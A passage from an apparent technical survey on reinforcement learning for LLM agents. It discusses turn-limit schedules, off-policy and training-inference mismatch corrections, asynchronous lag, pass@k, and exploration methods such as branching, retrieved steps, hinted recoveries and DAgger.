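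On large 9×9 Sudoku puzzles, with groups of eight attempts, 99.7% of groups were uninformative for a Qwen2.5-VL-7B model that had only seen demonstrations, compared with 54.7% for one that had first worked through smaller puzzles. Doubling the group size to 16 lowered these shares to 99.4% and 43.0%, so extra attempts made little difference until the model had some chance of success. After training, the model solved 21.9% of the 9×9 puzzles with the curriculum, 8.6% with dynamic sampling and 3.9% with plain GRPO. On the hardest tier, it solved only 1.7%. A Sudoku answer is one long response, so these results don't show how well the curriculum would work for an agent that uses tools.

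### Lengthening the horizon during training

For agents, a developer can also change the turn limit. A shorter limit can't raise the current policy's success rate on a given task, because it only cuts attempts off. It does reduce the compute spent on failed attempts and keeps long, aimless ones out of the gradient. Once the agent has mastered short tasks, raising the limit gives it a chance to complete tasks that need more turns.

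Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, compared turn limits for agents that answer questions by searching. With a limit of 10 turns, the reward rose quickly and then collapsed. With 5 turns, training was stable but the reward levelled off. Their method, ScalingInter-RL, starts with a short limit, raises it in stages, and ended with a higher reward than either fixed limit. Tai and colleagues also raise the limit while training their research agent, reasoning that extra tool calls early in training mostly prolong failed attempts.

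The schedule produced moderate final gains. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the score on the search tasks from 34.0% to 38.3% and on the crafting game TextCraft from 89% to 91%. On WebArena, a set of realistic websites, the score rose from 22% to 26%, or two more tasks out of 50.

A fixed schedule keeps raising the turn limit whether or not the agent can use the extra turns. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that AppWorld agents did about equally well with any fixed limit from 30 to 60 turns, although the longer attempts used more compute. After each update, its controller sets a target 10 turns above the length that covers 90% of recent successful attempts, then moves the limit a tenth of the way towards that target. If the limit is 15 and 90% of successes take at most 14 turns, the target is 24 and the next limit is 15.9. The table gives average success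 rates in per cent for Qwen2.5 models on AppWorld and on BFCL, a test of multi-turn function calling.

| Turn limit in training | 7B, AppWorld | 7B, BFCL | 14B, AppWorld | 14B, BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5 | 66.9 | 56.6 | 68.8 |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1 | 60.4 | 65.8 | 64.1 |
| Raised in steps to 50 | 37.3 | 55.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Raised steadily to 50 | 36.2 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 70.2 |
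| Elastic Horizon | 39.5 | 71.6 | 77.9 | 73.6 |

The controller came first in all four columns and used up to 25% fewer tokens per step than training with the fixed 50-turn limit. But a gradual start isn't always necessary. Pu and colleagues allowed 50 turns from the first update, and training under their full protocol did not collapse.

The controller adds another feedback loop because it sets the turn limit from the agent's successes. When successes are scarce, the limit doesn't change. If 90% of successes take at most 12 turns, the limit settles at 22, and a task that needs 30 turns keeps a success rate of zero until longer successful attempts raise the limit to at least 30.

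## Training on trajectories from an older or slightly different policy

A higher turn limit makes attempts take longer, and the slowest ones can hold up a whole training step. Most developers therefore accept some data that no longer match the policy they are updating. The mismatch adds an error to each update, and that error carries over into the next batch.

Making several updates from one batch is one cause of mismatch. Cai and colleagues, for example, sample 1,024 responses and make eight updates with them, so the last update uses data from a policy that is seven updates old. CANOPY avoids this by making one update per batch, but every update then needs its own batch, which takes longer to collect as attempts get longer.

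Asynchronous systems cause a second kind of mismatch because they update the weights while attempts are still running, whereas synchronous systems wait for every attempt in a batch to finish. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) splits the resulting lag into the part that builds up while the agent is working and the part that builds up while the finished attempt waits in a queue. Suppose an agent writes half its tokens with version 10 of the weights and half with version 12, and the trainer uses the attempt at version 15. The tokens are one version old on average when the attempt ends, and the queue adds three, for a total lag of four. Longer tasks increase the lag that builds up while the agent is working, because more updates happen before the attempt ends.

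Finally, the data can be off-policy even if the weights are identical. Most systems sample with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP. The two add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. *Trust Region Masking* (Li et al.) points out that the differences can be large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks the model uses. Longer attempts have more tokens at which this can happen.

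### The exact correction and its cost

In principle, importance ratios can correct all of these mismatches. The correct weight for the token at position t is the product of the importance ratios at every position up to and including t. The ratios before t correct for how often the policy reaches the state at t, and the ratio at t corrects for the action taken there.

PPO and GRPO weight each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one, and ignore the ratios of earlier tokens. If every token has a ratio of 1.001, then after 5,000 tokens the current policy is about 148 times as likely as the old one to have produced the text so far. GRPO still gives the next token a weight of 1.001, which is too close to 1 for clipping to apply. Clipping each token therefore limits neither the change in a trajectory's probability nor the change in how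 often the agent reaches each state.

Using the full product creates a different problem. Cai and colleagues show that if the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the variance of the product after t tokens is:

exp(tσ²) − 1

With σ = 0.05, the variance is 11 after 1,000 tokens and about 270,000 after 5,000. By a standard rule of thumb, n weighted samples are worth about n/(1 + variance) on-policy samples, so a batch of 128 trajectories would be worth about ten at 1,000 tokens and less than one at 5,000. The correction is right on average, but it is too noisy to be useful with any batch of practical size.

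Clipping can also fail at a single token. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900. When the advantage is negative, PPO's objective uses the full 900, because clipping only limits how much the ratio can raise the objective. Li and colleagues therefore discard the whole response if the KL divergence at any token exceeds a limit. Removing only that token would change the gradient but not reduce the difference between the two policies, and later tokens would still depend on the removed token.

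The rule discards long responses more often than short ones. If each token has a 0.01% chance of breaking the limit, the rule keeps 61% of 5,000-token responses but fewer than 1% of 50,000-token ones.

### Trajectory-aware policy optimisation

Cai and colleagues' own method, Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization (TAPO), tries to keep the correction for changing states without its enormous variance. The derivation starts by writing the new policy's expected reward as an average over the old policy's trajectories, each weighted by its full importance ratio. Differentiating this average gives the gradient at step t as an average over the old policy's data of:

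(d′ₜ(s) / dₜ(s)) · (π′(a | s) / π(a | s)) · ∇log π′(a | s) · A(s, a)

Here π is the old policy and π′ the new one, dₜ and d′ₜ are their probabilities of reaching state s at step t, and A is the advantage under the new policy. GRPO's gradient leaves out the first factor.

In many environments, that factor is hard to estimate because different paths can lead to the same state. A language model's state is the whole text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce, so the factor is the product of the importance ratios of all the earlier tokens. Multiplying it by the current token's ratio gives the full product Rₜ.

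To make this usable, TAPO replaces Rₜ with the geometric mean of its factors, Rₜ^(1/t). Under the same assumptions as before, the variance of this mean shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. Because the means cluster more tightly around 1 at later positions, TAPO also narrows the clipping band along the response, from 0.2 either side of 1 at the first token to 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it at the last. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, the upper edge is about 1.019 at token 100 and 1.005 at token 1,000.

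The geometric mean removes most of the correction along with the noise. In the earlier example, it reduces a weight of 148 back to 1.001. If the geometric mean over 20,000 tokens is at the last token's upper limit of 1.0004, the full ratio is still nearly 3,000. TAPO therefore mainly uses the accumulated drift to decide which tokens to leave out of the update, and doesn't restore the new policy's state distribution.

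The ablations are consistent with this explanation. Training was very unstable with the full product and collapsed suddenly without clipping. A fixed clipping band of 0.2 was too loose for later tokens, while a fixed band as narrow as TAPO's final band restricted early tokens and slowed learning.

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base and compared average scores (%) on four mathematics competitions and four programming benchmarks. DPPO is the divergence-based method from Qi and colleagues, and RIPO is an earlier method that shares some authors with TAPO.

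| Method | Text covered by the ratio | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | One token | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| GSPO | Whole response | 35.1 | 53.7 |
| DPPO | One token | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| RIPO | One token | 40.5 | 57.2 |
| TAPO | Everything up to the token | 41.0 | 58.6 |

TAPO also had the highest average on models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In mathematics, it averaged 14.6% on the smaller model and 29.5% on the larger one, compared with 11.1% and 24.2% for GRPO. On the 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO and GSPO eventually collapsed as responses grew longer, while TAPO kept improving.

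TAPO's large gain over GRPO shows that controlling drift matters. Its half-point lead over RIPO in mathematics is too small to show that the ratio has to include the preceding text. The tests also use single responses, so they don't show how well TAPO would train agents that call tools.

### Ratios for whole responses and single turns

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) gives every token in a response the same ratio, the geometric mean of all the token ratios, and clips the response as a unit. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives two reasons for this. Single-token ratios are often numerically unstable, and if the reward applies to a whole response, the correction should too.

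Because GSPO's ratio averages over all the tokens in an attempt, a large change concentrated in a few tokens may barely affect it. Suppose an update makes each token of a 20-token search query 1.05 times as likely and leaves the attempt's other 980 tokens unchanged. The query becomes 2.65 times as likely, but GSPO's ratio for the attempt is only 1.001. That is still above the upper limit of 1.0004 used in Cai and colleagues' experiments, so if the attempt had a positive advantage, all of its tokens would drop out of the update, including the 980 that hadn't changed.

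GSPO's benefit may come from clipping rather than from its importance weights. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO with and without these weights on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Both versions clipped whole responses, and their learning curves mostly overlapped.

For agents, one compromise is a turn-level ratio, which is the geometric mean of the token ratios within each turn. The search query above would get 1.05 and the other turns would get 1. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2025) developed this ratio in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* after a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 search agent collapsed under ordinary PPO. Shortly before the collapse, the importance ratios of formatting tokens varied widely. The agent then increasingly failed to produce valid tool calls, and the gradients exploded.

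Turn-level ratios reduced the size of the gradients by several orders of magnitude, but performance still dropped sharply at times. Li and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the gradient that clipping removed from each mini-batch. When it was above 1, they divided the update by it, so that a batch that was far off-policy changed the weights less.

With turn-level ratios and rescaling, PPO maintained its performance on two question-answering datasets where ordinary PPO collapsed. For GRPO, Li and colleagues kept single-token ratios and added only the rescaling. After one epoch on medical questions, this version averaged 55.3% across five benchmarks, compared with 53.9% for PPO with both changes and 51.6% for GSPO. Rescaling evidently accounts for much of the stability, and turn-level ratios aren't always necessary.

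Truncated ratios are simpler. *FP8-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training with low-precision numbers, explains two common forms, capping extreme weights and masking unreliable tokens or responses. A cap of 2 turns a weight of 148 into 2. Capping controls the variance but gives too little weight to the states that the new policy reaches much more often.

### Identical weights, different probabilities

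Developers usually correct for lag and for numerical differences with the same ratios, which makes it hard to tell which problem a method solves. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two problems with a *mismatch ratio*, which compares the trainer's and the sampler's probabilities under the same weights, and an *update ratio*, which compares the trainer's probabilities after and before an update. Their product is the full ratio for one token, which corrects for the choice of that token but not for how often the policy reaches the preceding text.

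*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) uses VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities exactly match the trainer's, to isolate the numerical problem. In one sentence generated with an ordinary sampler, Qwen3-8B produced "The problem states that", while the trainer's probabilities favored a colon and a line break after "states". Most other tokens in the sentence had nearly the same probability in the sampler and the trainer.

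Small numerical differences were enough to ruin one training run of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The run used one update per batch, so only the sampler's arithmetic made the data off-policy. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the validation score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the validation score reached 0.534.

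GRPO's clipping didn't stop the numerical mismatch between the sampler and the trainer from harming training. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. When the trainer recalculated the old probabilities, the ratio left out the mismatch, and the reward eventually fell to nearly zero. When the system used the sampler's own probabilities, the reward still fell to about 0.4, because an update could change the trainer's probabilities without changing the sampler's in the same way. In a separate check of the first ten steps, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none under VeXact.

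Truncating the mismatch ratios and rejecting responses with a large accumulated mismatch brought training close to the VeXact run. But these corrections discard some useful data, and the researchers acknowledge that the thresholds are hard to choose without an exact reference.

Other methods reduce the mismatch at its source. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) traces the mismatch to BF16, the number format that most developers use for training. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart, compared with 1/1,024 in the older FP16 format. Switching to FP16 virtually eliminated the mismatch. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) instead made both programs do their arithmetic in the same order, which raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 60% to 73%. Fixing the order usually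 slows sampling, and the delay grows as attempts get longer.

### How much lag training tolerates

A lag of ten updates can be harmless or can ruin training, depending on how far each update moves the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and the number of updates between weight transfers to the sampler. With 16 updates between transfers, the data are 0 to 15 updates old. The table shows the update at which reward collapsed. Results were identical for the Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

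| Updates between transfers | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Training was stable when the product of the interval and the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and it collapsed when the product was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the interval therefore required roughly halving the learning rate.

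Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended on the learning rate and not on the interval. A run that improves for 300 updates may therefore still collapse later. Lower learning rates can also stabilize training rather than only delay collapse, since four runs with an interval of 32 and learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁸ lasted about 1,400 updates without collapsing.

The collapse times are approximate because Song and colleagues could locate a collapse only at a weight transfer, and most settings had a single run. Qwen3-8B, tested only at an interval of 16, followed the same inverse relationship but lasted twice as long before collapsing at the highest learning rates, so developers would have to measure these limits again for each model.

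A larger lag can look harmless at first. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), a run with a lag of 1 held a benchmark score near 0.30, while an otherwise identical run with a lag of 8 peaked at about 0.34, then fell to about 0.14 by step 449. *BAPO* (2025) found that entropy fell faster and clipping affected more tokens as lag increased.

Correction methods let training tolerate more lag. *GAC* (2026) introduces a method that controls the alignment of gradients. With Qwen3-8B, it reached 53.7% accuracy at a lag of 16, compared with 53.8% for on-policy training. Other off-policy methods scored four to five points lower. At a lag of 32, plain GRPO collapsed and GAC remained stable. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that M2PO, which masks tokens with extreme ratios, averaged 58.5% with nearly on-policy data and 56.9% in a much more off-policy setting.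 The paper's own method scored 1.4 points higher than M2PO in the second setting, which nearly matched M2PO's score with nearly on-policy data.

### The price of staying on-policy

The case for strictly on-policy training is strongest when developers compare runs with the same number of updates. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, by Li and colleagues, compares average percentage scores on six mathematics benchmarks, using each run's best evaluation within 300 steps. An 8-billion-parameter model answered in a single response, while a 4-billion-parameter model could run code over several turns.

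| Training | 8B, single response | 4B, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1 | 45.1 |
| Asynchronous | 36.3 | 29.2 |
| Asynchronous with M2PO | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| Asynchronous with PACE | 41.3 | 47.9 |

Plain asynchronous training lost 5 points on single responses and 16 over several turns. This fits the expectation that lag hurts longer interactions more, though the two results also come from different models and tasks. Synchronous training also has no correction to tune, and it makes failures easier to diagnose.

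Waiting for fresh trajectories slows training. On six GPUs, a synchronous step took 97 seconds and an asynchronous step took 26, so a developer could make nearly four asynchronous updates in the time of one synchronous update. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) argues that stale data remain useful and that ordinary clipping discards much of their signal. Widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restored strong early learning but left training vulnerable to collapse. The paper traced this problem to tokens with negative advantages that the current policy had already made much less likely.

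Li and colleagues' method, PACE, keeps the speed of asynchronous training but removes some of the stale data. When sampling outpaces training, finished attempts wait in a queue and become stale without making training any faster. PACE discards roughly the share of attempts that exceeds a target queue size, so if the queue holds 150 attempts and the target is 100, it rejects about a third.

The filter chooses which attempts to reject mainly by age. Time spent in the queue counts in full, while lag from the sampling stage counts less if the updated policy still gives the text similar probabilities. Without this adjustment, the filter would tend to discard long attempts, which often come from harder problems. Ranking by age alone lowered the scores by about two points, to 39.2% and 45.8%.

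A step with PACE took 28 seconds. On single responses, PACE matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time. The extra GPU time for strict on-policy training therefore looks hard to justify once a system controls lag well, though uncontrolled lag can waste more GPU time than it saves. This conclusion rests mostly on results from mathematics problems, and attempts at agent tasks can vary much more in length.

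Even synchronous training isn't strictly on-policy if the sampler and trainer compute different probabilities for the same tokens. Rounding differences between the two can make a run collapse, even when the developer waits for all trajectories to finish before each update.

### Updating one agent in a team

An agent's data can become stale even if its own weights haven't changed. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of language models that take turns writing in a shared conversation. Developers can update the agents one at a time using a single set of saved trajectories. But after the first agent changes, the second will see messages that differ from those in the saved data, and the third will see messages from two changed teammates.

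Suppose each update shifts the distribution of conversations by at most one unit. With saved trajectories, the first agent's update carries an error of up to one unit, the second up to two, and so on. The total for n agents is at most n(n + 1)/2, which is 6 for three agents and 36 for eight. Sampling new trajectories before each update lowers these limits to 3 and 8. The argument resembles the earlier one for the bound that grew with the square of the horizon, with agents in place of steps.

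TeamTR samples new trajectories after each agent's update and limits the KL divergence of each update. In teams of Qwen3-1.7B models, the measured gap between saved and current data grew as the number of agents to the power 1.94 when the team reused trajectories, and to the power 1.07 with TeamTR. With eight agents, accuracy on MATH-500 was 58.7% with reused trajectories and 87.9% with TeamTR.

A team of three 8-billion-parameter agents scored 71.1% on AIME 2024 with reused trajectories, 79.3% with new trajectories sampled after every second update, and 88.1% with TeamTR. Removing the KL limit lowered the score to 68.3%, so new data alone didn't keep the team stable. On τ-bench, where agents use tools to handle customer requests, TeamTR raised single-attempt success from 45.6% to 52.9%.

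Xie and colleagues report that TeamTR needs about 11% more sampling and 12% more time per update than the baseline. The two methods had similar budgets (49,200 and 44,300 trajectories), so these figures don't show the overhead of collecting three full-sized batches instead of one. The guarantee also covers only teams in which one agent acts at a time. Agents that work in parallel can change one another's situations before any of them has finished.

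## Sampling beyond what the policy already does

Fresh trajectories match the current policy, but they show only what that policy already does. Entropy bonuses make the agent's choices more varied without directing it to any particular missing strategy.

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing good behaviour more frequent, while others argue that it can produce behaviour the starting model lacked.

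### When the starting model overtakes the trained one

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. It measured pass@k, the share of tasks solved by at least one of k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt per task, but the original models overtook them when given many attempts.

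As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose the starting model solves each task in a test with probability 0.1 per attempt. After training, it solves 70% of the tasks with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per task | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 63% |
| 4 | 34% | 70% |
| 12 | 72% | 70% |
| 32 | 97% | 70% |

Training could produce this pattern by making common strategies more frequent while losing the rare ones that some tasks need.

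The researchers also found that the starting models already sample the kinds of reasoning the trained models use. They conclude that a model's starting abilities limit what it can do after this kind of training. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, did add new patterns of reasoning.

### Longer training, curricula and tools

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that most runs stop too early and cover too narrow a range of tasks. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture that included logic puzzles, and periodically reset the reference model for the KL penalty. The trained model had a higher pass@k than its starting model on many tasks, including some that the starting model failed on every attempt.

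*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for curricula. In the Sudoku experiment described earlier, practice on small puzzles made successes on large ones common enough to learn from, which suggests why a curriculum might help.

Agents that use tools may also behave differently from models that answer in a single response. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen models to solve competition mathematics with a code interpreter. They first fine-tuned the models on complete demonstrations of tool use, then compared several versions of GRPO. A version with a higher upper clipping limit and a penalty for overlong answers raised both average accuracy and pass@32 by over 10% on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. A more conservative version, with tighter clipping and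 a strong KL penalty, showed the usual trade-off between these two measures.

Yu and colleagues attribute the joint improvement to the information that tools bring into an attempt. Part of the improvement may also have come from correcting the original models' poor tool use. Qwen3-4B scored 63.3% on AIME 2024 without tools and only 17.9% with them. The final agent scored 72.6% with tools, so most of its gain on that test restored an ability the model already had. On AIME 2025, the original model scored 47.4% without tools and the final agent scored 70.0% with them, which is better evidence that the agent gained a new ability.

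The choice of demonstrations also mattered a lot. Before any reinforcement learning, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on real tool-use trajectories gave a pass@32 of 75.7% on AIME 2024. Fine-tuning it on synthetic trajectories, made by replacing some reasoning steps with tool calls, gave 35.2%. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning need not lower pass@32, but much of what the agent could do came from the demonstrations. The pass@k curves might still cross at a larger k.

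### What pass@k can and cannot show

Whether training has added an ability depends on how many attempts count as a fair test. A language model gives every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce any solution that fits within its length limit, even before training. But if a solution has a probability of one in a million, the model needs about 3 million attempts for a 95% chance of finding it. Training that raises the probability to one half makes the solution available in practice.

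The difference is especially large for long tasks. Suppose a successful trajectory takes 50 decisions, and the starting model would make each of them with probability 0.5. It would then produce the whole trajectory about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Judged by a measure that averages over tokens, such as perplexity, the model would seem to know how to do the task already. An agent's new behaviour may therefore combine familiar steps in a way that the starting model would almost never have sampled.

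Pass@k can also exaggerate what a model knows. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would still include the right one 63% of the time. At large k, researchers have to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

A high pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. That is easy for a program with tests, but a shopping agent that can buy only once gets no benefit from the other 31 attempts in pass@32. Pass@k also averages over tasks, so an unchanged score can hide that the model has learned to solve some tasks and can no longer solve others.

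In training, if k is the group size, a task's pass@k is the probability that a group contains at least one success. When this is close to zero even at the largest practical group size, the agent needs trajectories that it would not produce by starting at the beginning of the task and acting alone.

### Returning to promising states

One remedy is to start some attempts partway through the task. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues developed this idea in Go-Explore (2019), an algorithm for video games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player needs many correct moves before earning any points. Go-Explore kept an archive of the situations it had reached. It repeatedly picked one, restored the game to that point and explored from there. Once it had found high-scoring routes, a second stage trained a policy to follow them reliably from the start of the game. A 2021 version could also learn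 to return to archived situations by playing instead of restoring the game.

Suppose a task has two stages, and the agent completes each with probability 0.02. Starting from the beginning every time, it needs 2,500 attempts on average for one success. If it saves the state at the end of the first stage, it needs about 50 attempts to get there and another 50 to finish.

Several methods for language-model agents apply the same principle within a single batch by letting one attempt split into several branches instead of sampling every attempt separately. ARPO adds branches where the model's entropy rises after a tool call, and Tree-GRPO organises the attempts as a search tree. *RAPO* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for both methods and for GRPO on ten datasets covering mathematics and questions that require searching. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GRPO averaged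 46.7%, Tree-GRPO 49.1% and ARPO 49.3%.

Branching also saves computation. Eight separate attempts of 20 turns take 160 turns, whereas eight branches that share their first ten turns take 90. The agent still chooses every action, so the actions remain on-policy. However, the batch contains extra data from wherever the algorithm branched, so the states do not appear at their usual frequencies.

Because all eight branches share their first ten turns, a fatal mistake in those turns makes every branch fail, and the group gives no signal. Branching also requires an environment that can restore a saved state exactly, which a simulator can do but a live website usually can't.

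### Retrieving steps from another agent

Branching changes where the agent starts, but it still has to find the next useful action. Retrieval-Augmented Policy Optimization (RAPO) supplies some steps from another agent. Before training, Zhang and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter agent attempt every training question several times. They kept the attempts with the highest rewards and cut them into single steps, each containing some reasoning, a tool call and the tool's result. They stored each step with the history that led to it.

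Some training attempts are ordinary. In the others, the agent takes the first step itself, and at every later step the system has a 50% chance of inserting a stored step instead. The system picks the stored step whose history most resembles the agent's own, and the agent continues from there.

The update trains only on the agent's own tokens, not on the inserted text. Those tokens are on-policy given the context before them, but the agent would rarely have produced that context by itself. The usual per-token importance ratio doesn't correct for this difference in states.

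RAPO also scores each retrieval by how far it reduces the model's entropy. With H₁ as the average token entropy of the step before the retrieval and H₂ that of the step after it, the score is:

H₁ · tanh(2(H₁ − H₂) / H₁)

If entropy falls from 1.0 to 0.6, the score is 0.66. The same proportional drop from 0.2 to 0.12 scores only 0.13. The formula therefore gives higher scores to retrievals that make an uncertain agent more confident, although an agent can also become more confident in a wrong answer.

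This score scales the ordinary advantage up or down, so a failed attempt gets a larger penalty if its retrievals scored well. RAPO also multiplies the importance ratios in attempts with retrieved text, to make up for the tokens that the update ignores. That multiplier can't exceed the usual upper clipping limit of 1.2, or tokens with positive advantages would start outside the limit and contribute nothing to the update.

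With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, RAPO averaged 51.3%, compared with 46.7% for GRPO and 49.6% for AEPO, the best of the other methods. RAPO still beat GRPO when the researchers replaced every retrieved step with a random one. They interpret this as robustness, but it also means that the gain can't come only from retrieving relevant steps. The extra variety may help by itself, and so may the changes to the advantages.

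Training steps were faster than with GRPO because the agent wrote less text, though this comparison leaves out the time spent collecting the other agent's attempts beforehand. Inserted steps may also be less suitable for tasks where actions change the environment. A search result from the other agent's attempt is still true, but a stored message saying that size xx-large was selected would be false if the current agent hadn't selected it.

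### Recoveries with a hint

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026), by contrast, lets the agent take every action but gives it advice after a mistake. Li and Cai found that the agent rarely recovered from mistakes without training. They used GPT-5.6 Terra to examine Qwen3-8B's attempts at two tests of multi-turn tool use. It found errors in 84% of the attempts, and the agent later corrected only 19% of its wrong steps.

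Training starts with eight ordinary attempts at each task. The algorithm looks for two opportunities to recover:

- **Diverging attempts.** Two attempts share the same beginning, then act differently and earn different rewards. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compares them and writes a hint for the worse one.
- **Loops.** An attempt repeats the same actions and gets the same results. The stronger model suggests something else to try.

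In either case, the system restores the environment to a saved point, adds the hint to the latest observation, and lets the agent continue. The new actions get an advantage based on the difference between the new reward and the original attempt's reward.

Before the update, the system removes the hint so that the agent learns to recover without one, but this creates a mismatch between the data and the policy. Suppose the agent would choose the right action with probability 0.6 after reading the hint but only 0.01 without it. The action is 60 times as common in the data as it would be on-policy. An exact importance ratio would give it a sixtieth of the weight, and the average update would be as small as it is without hints. If both probabilities in the ratio are computed without the hint, the ratio starts at 1, so the update raises the rare action's probability much more.

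The stronger push is useful if the agent could have worked out the action from what it had already seen. If the hint contained information the agent didn't have, the update trains it to guess. For example, a hint based on a successful attempt might point to a particular file before anything in the current attempt suggests opening it.

ReflectPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's overall score from 39.6% to 45.4%, compared with 42.8% for the best baseline, GiGPO. The gain came partly from ReflectPO's credit rule, since an agent trained with that rule but without guided recoveries scored 43.2%. The recoveries added about two points. The share of wrong steps that the agent later corrected was only 2.5 points higher than with Reinforce++, a simpler algorithm, so the final agent still recovered from relatively few of its mistakes.

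The method can add up to 192 guided recoveries to each training step. Even when the text of these recoveries was counted, the 4-billion-parameter model learned more from the same amount of text with this method than with Reinforce++. The developer also has to run the stronger model and save the environment's state after every action where the agent might need to resume.

### A teacher that labels the agent's own states

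A teacher can also show the agent what to do at every turn. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li and colleagues trained software agents with the imitation algorithm DAgger, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters as students and a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher.

At each turn, the teacher acts with probability β and the student acts otherwise. The student then trains on the action the teacher would have taken at every turn, including those where the student acted. β falls over successive rounds. Early in training, the teacher keeps attempts from going badly wrong. Later, the student increasingly reaches the situations that its own mistakes create and learns from what the teacher would do in them.

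The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues that each model resolved. Li and colleagues left out 34 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because the software would not build in their environment.

| Training | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Imitating the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
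| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to the student's tokens. A weak student spends much of its early training in hopeless situations, so the teacher's guidance helps little there. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller DAgger model resolved 20% of a 100-task subset, compared with 13% for on-policy distillation. The comparison with GRPO is less informative because GRPO trained on only 293 tasks, while the other methods had 2,338 available.

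Li and colleagues also measured how far the student's choices diverged from the teacher's in situations the student had reached by itself. With ordinary imitation, the KL divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and later rose to 0.126. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This is what one would expect if ordinary imitation had left the student unprepared for the consequences of its own mistakes.

DAgger brings the training states closer to the student's own distribution, but the actions it trains on still come from the teacher. It needs no importance ratios because it trains the student to copy those actions and does not estimate the student's expected reward. Even a little help from the teacher changes the states considerably over a long task. If the teacher has a 10% chance of acting on each turn, the student acts alone throughout only 0.5% of 50-turn attempts.

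DAgger's main drawback is that it queries the teacher at every turn, including those on which the student acts. The teacher only has to supply text, so it can be a closed model, whereas on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities. Copying also biases the student towards the teacher's methods. The loss does not include the task reward, so if the student finds a better solution than the teacher's, DAgger still trains it to do what the teacher would have done.

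Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) proposed a related method called on-policy expert corrections, in which the student begins an attempt and an expert takes over midway. Li and colleagues tested a similar handover, shown in the table as "Student starts, teacher finishes". It beat on-policy distillation by about one point with both models but did worse than switching between student and teacher turn by turn.

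### Joining attempts from different updates

An agent may have discovered every part of a solution, but in different attempts. Suppose that early in training, a household agent finds a mug but doesn't know how to heat it. Fifty updates later, it starts a similar attempt, picks up the mug by chance and heats it. An algorithm that discards each batch after use can't connect the two attempts.

Gan (2026), in *TIGPO*, keeps a map of each training task across updates. The states are points on the map, and the actions that the agent has tried are the links between them. An action gets more credit if it leads to a state closer to success:

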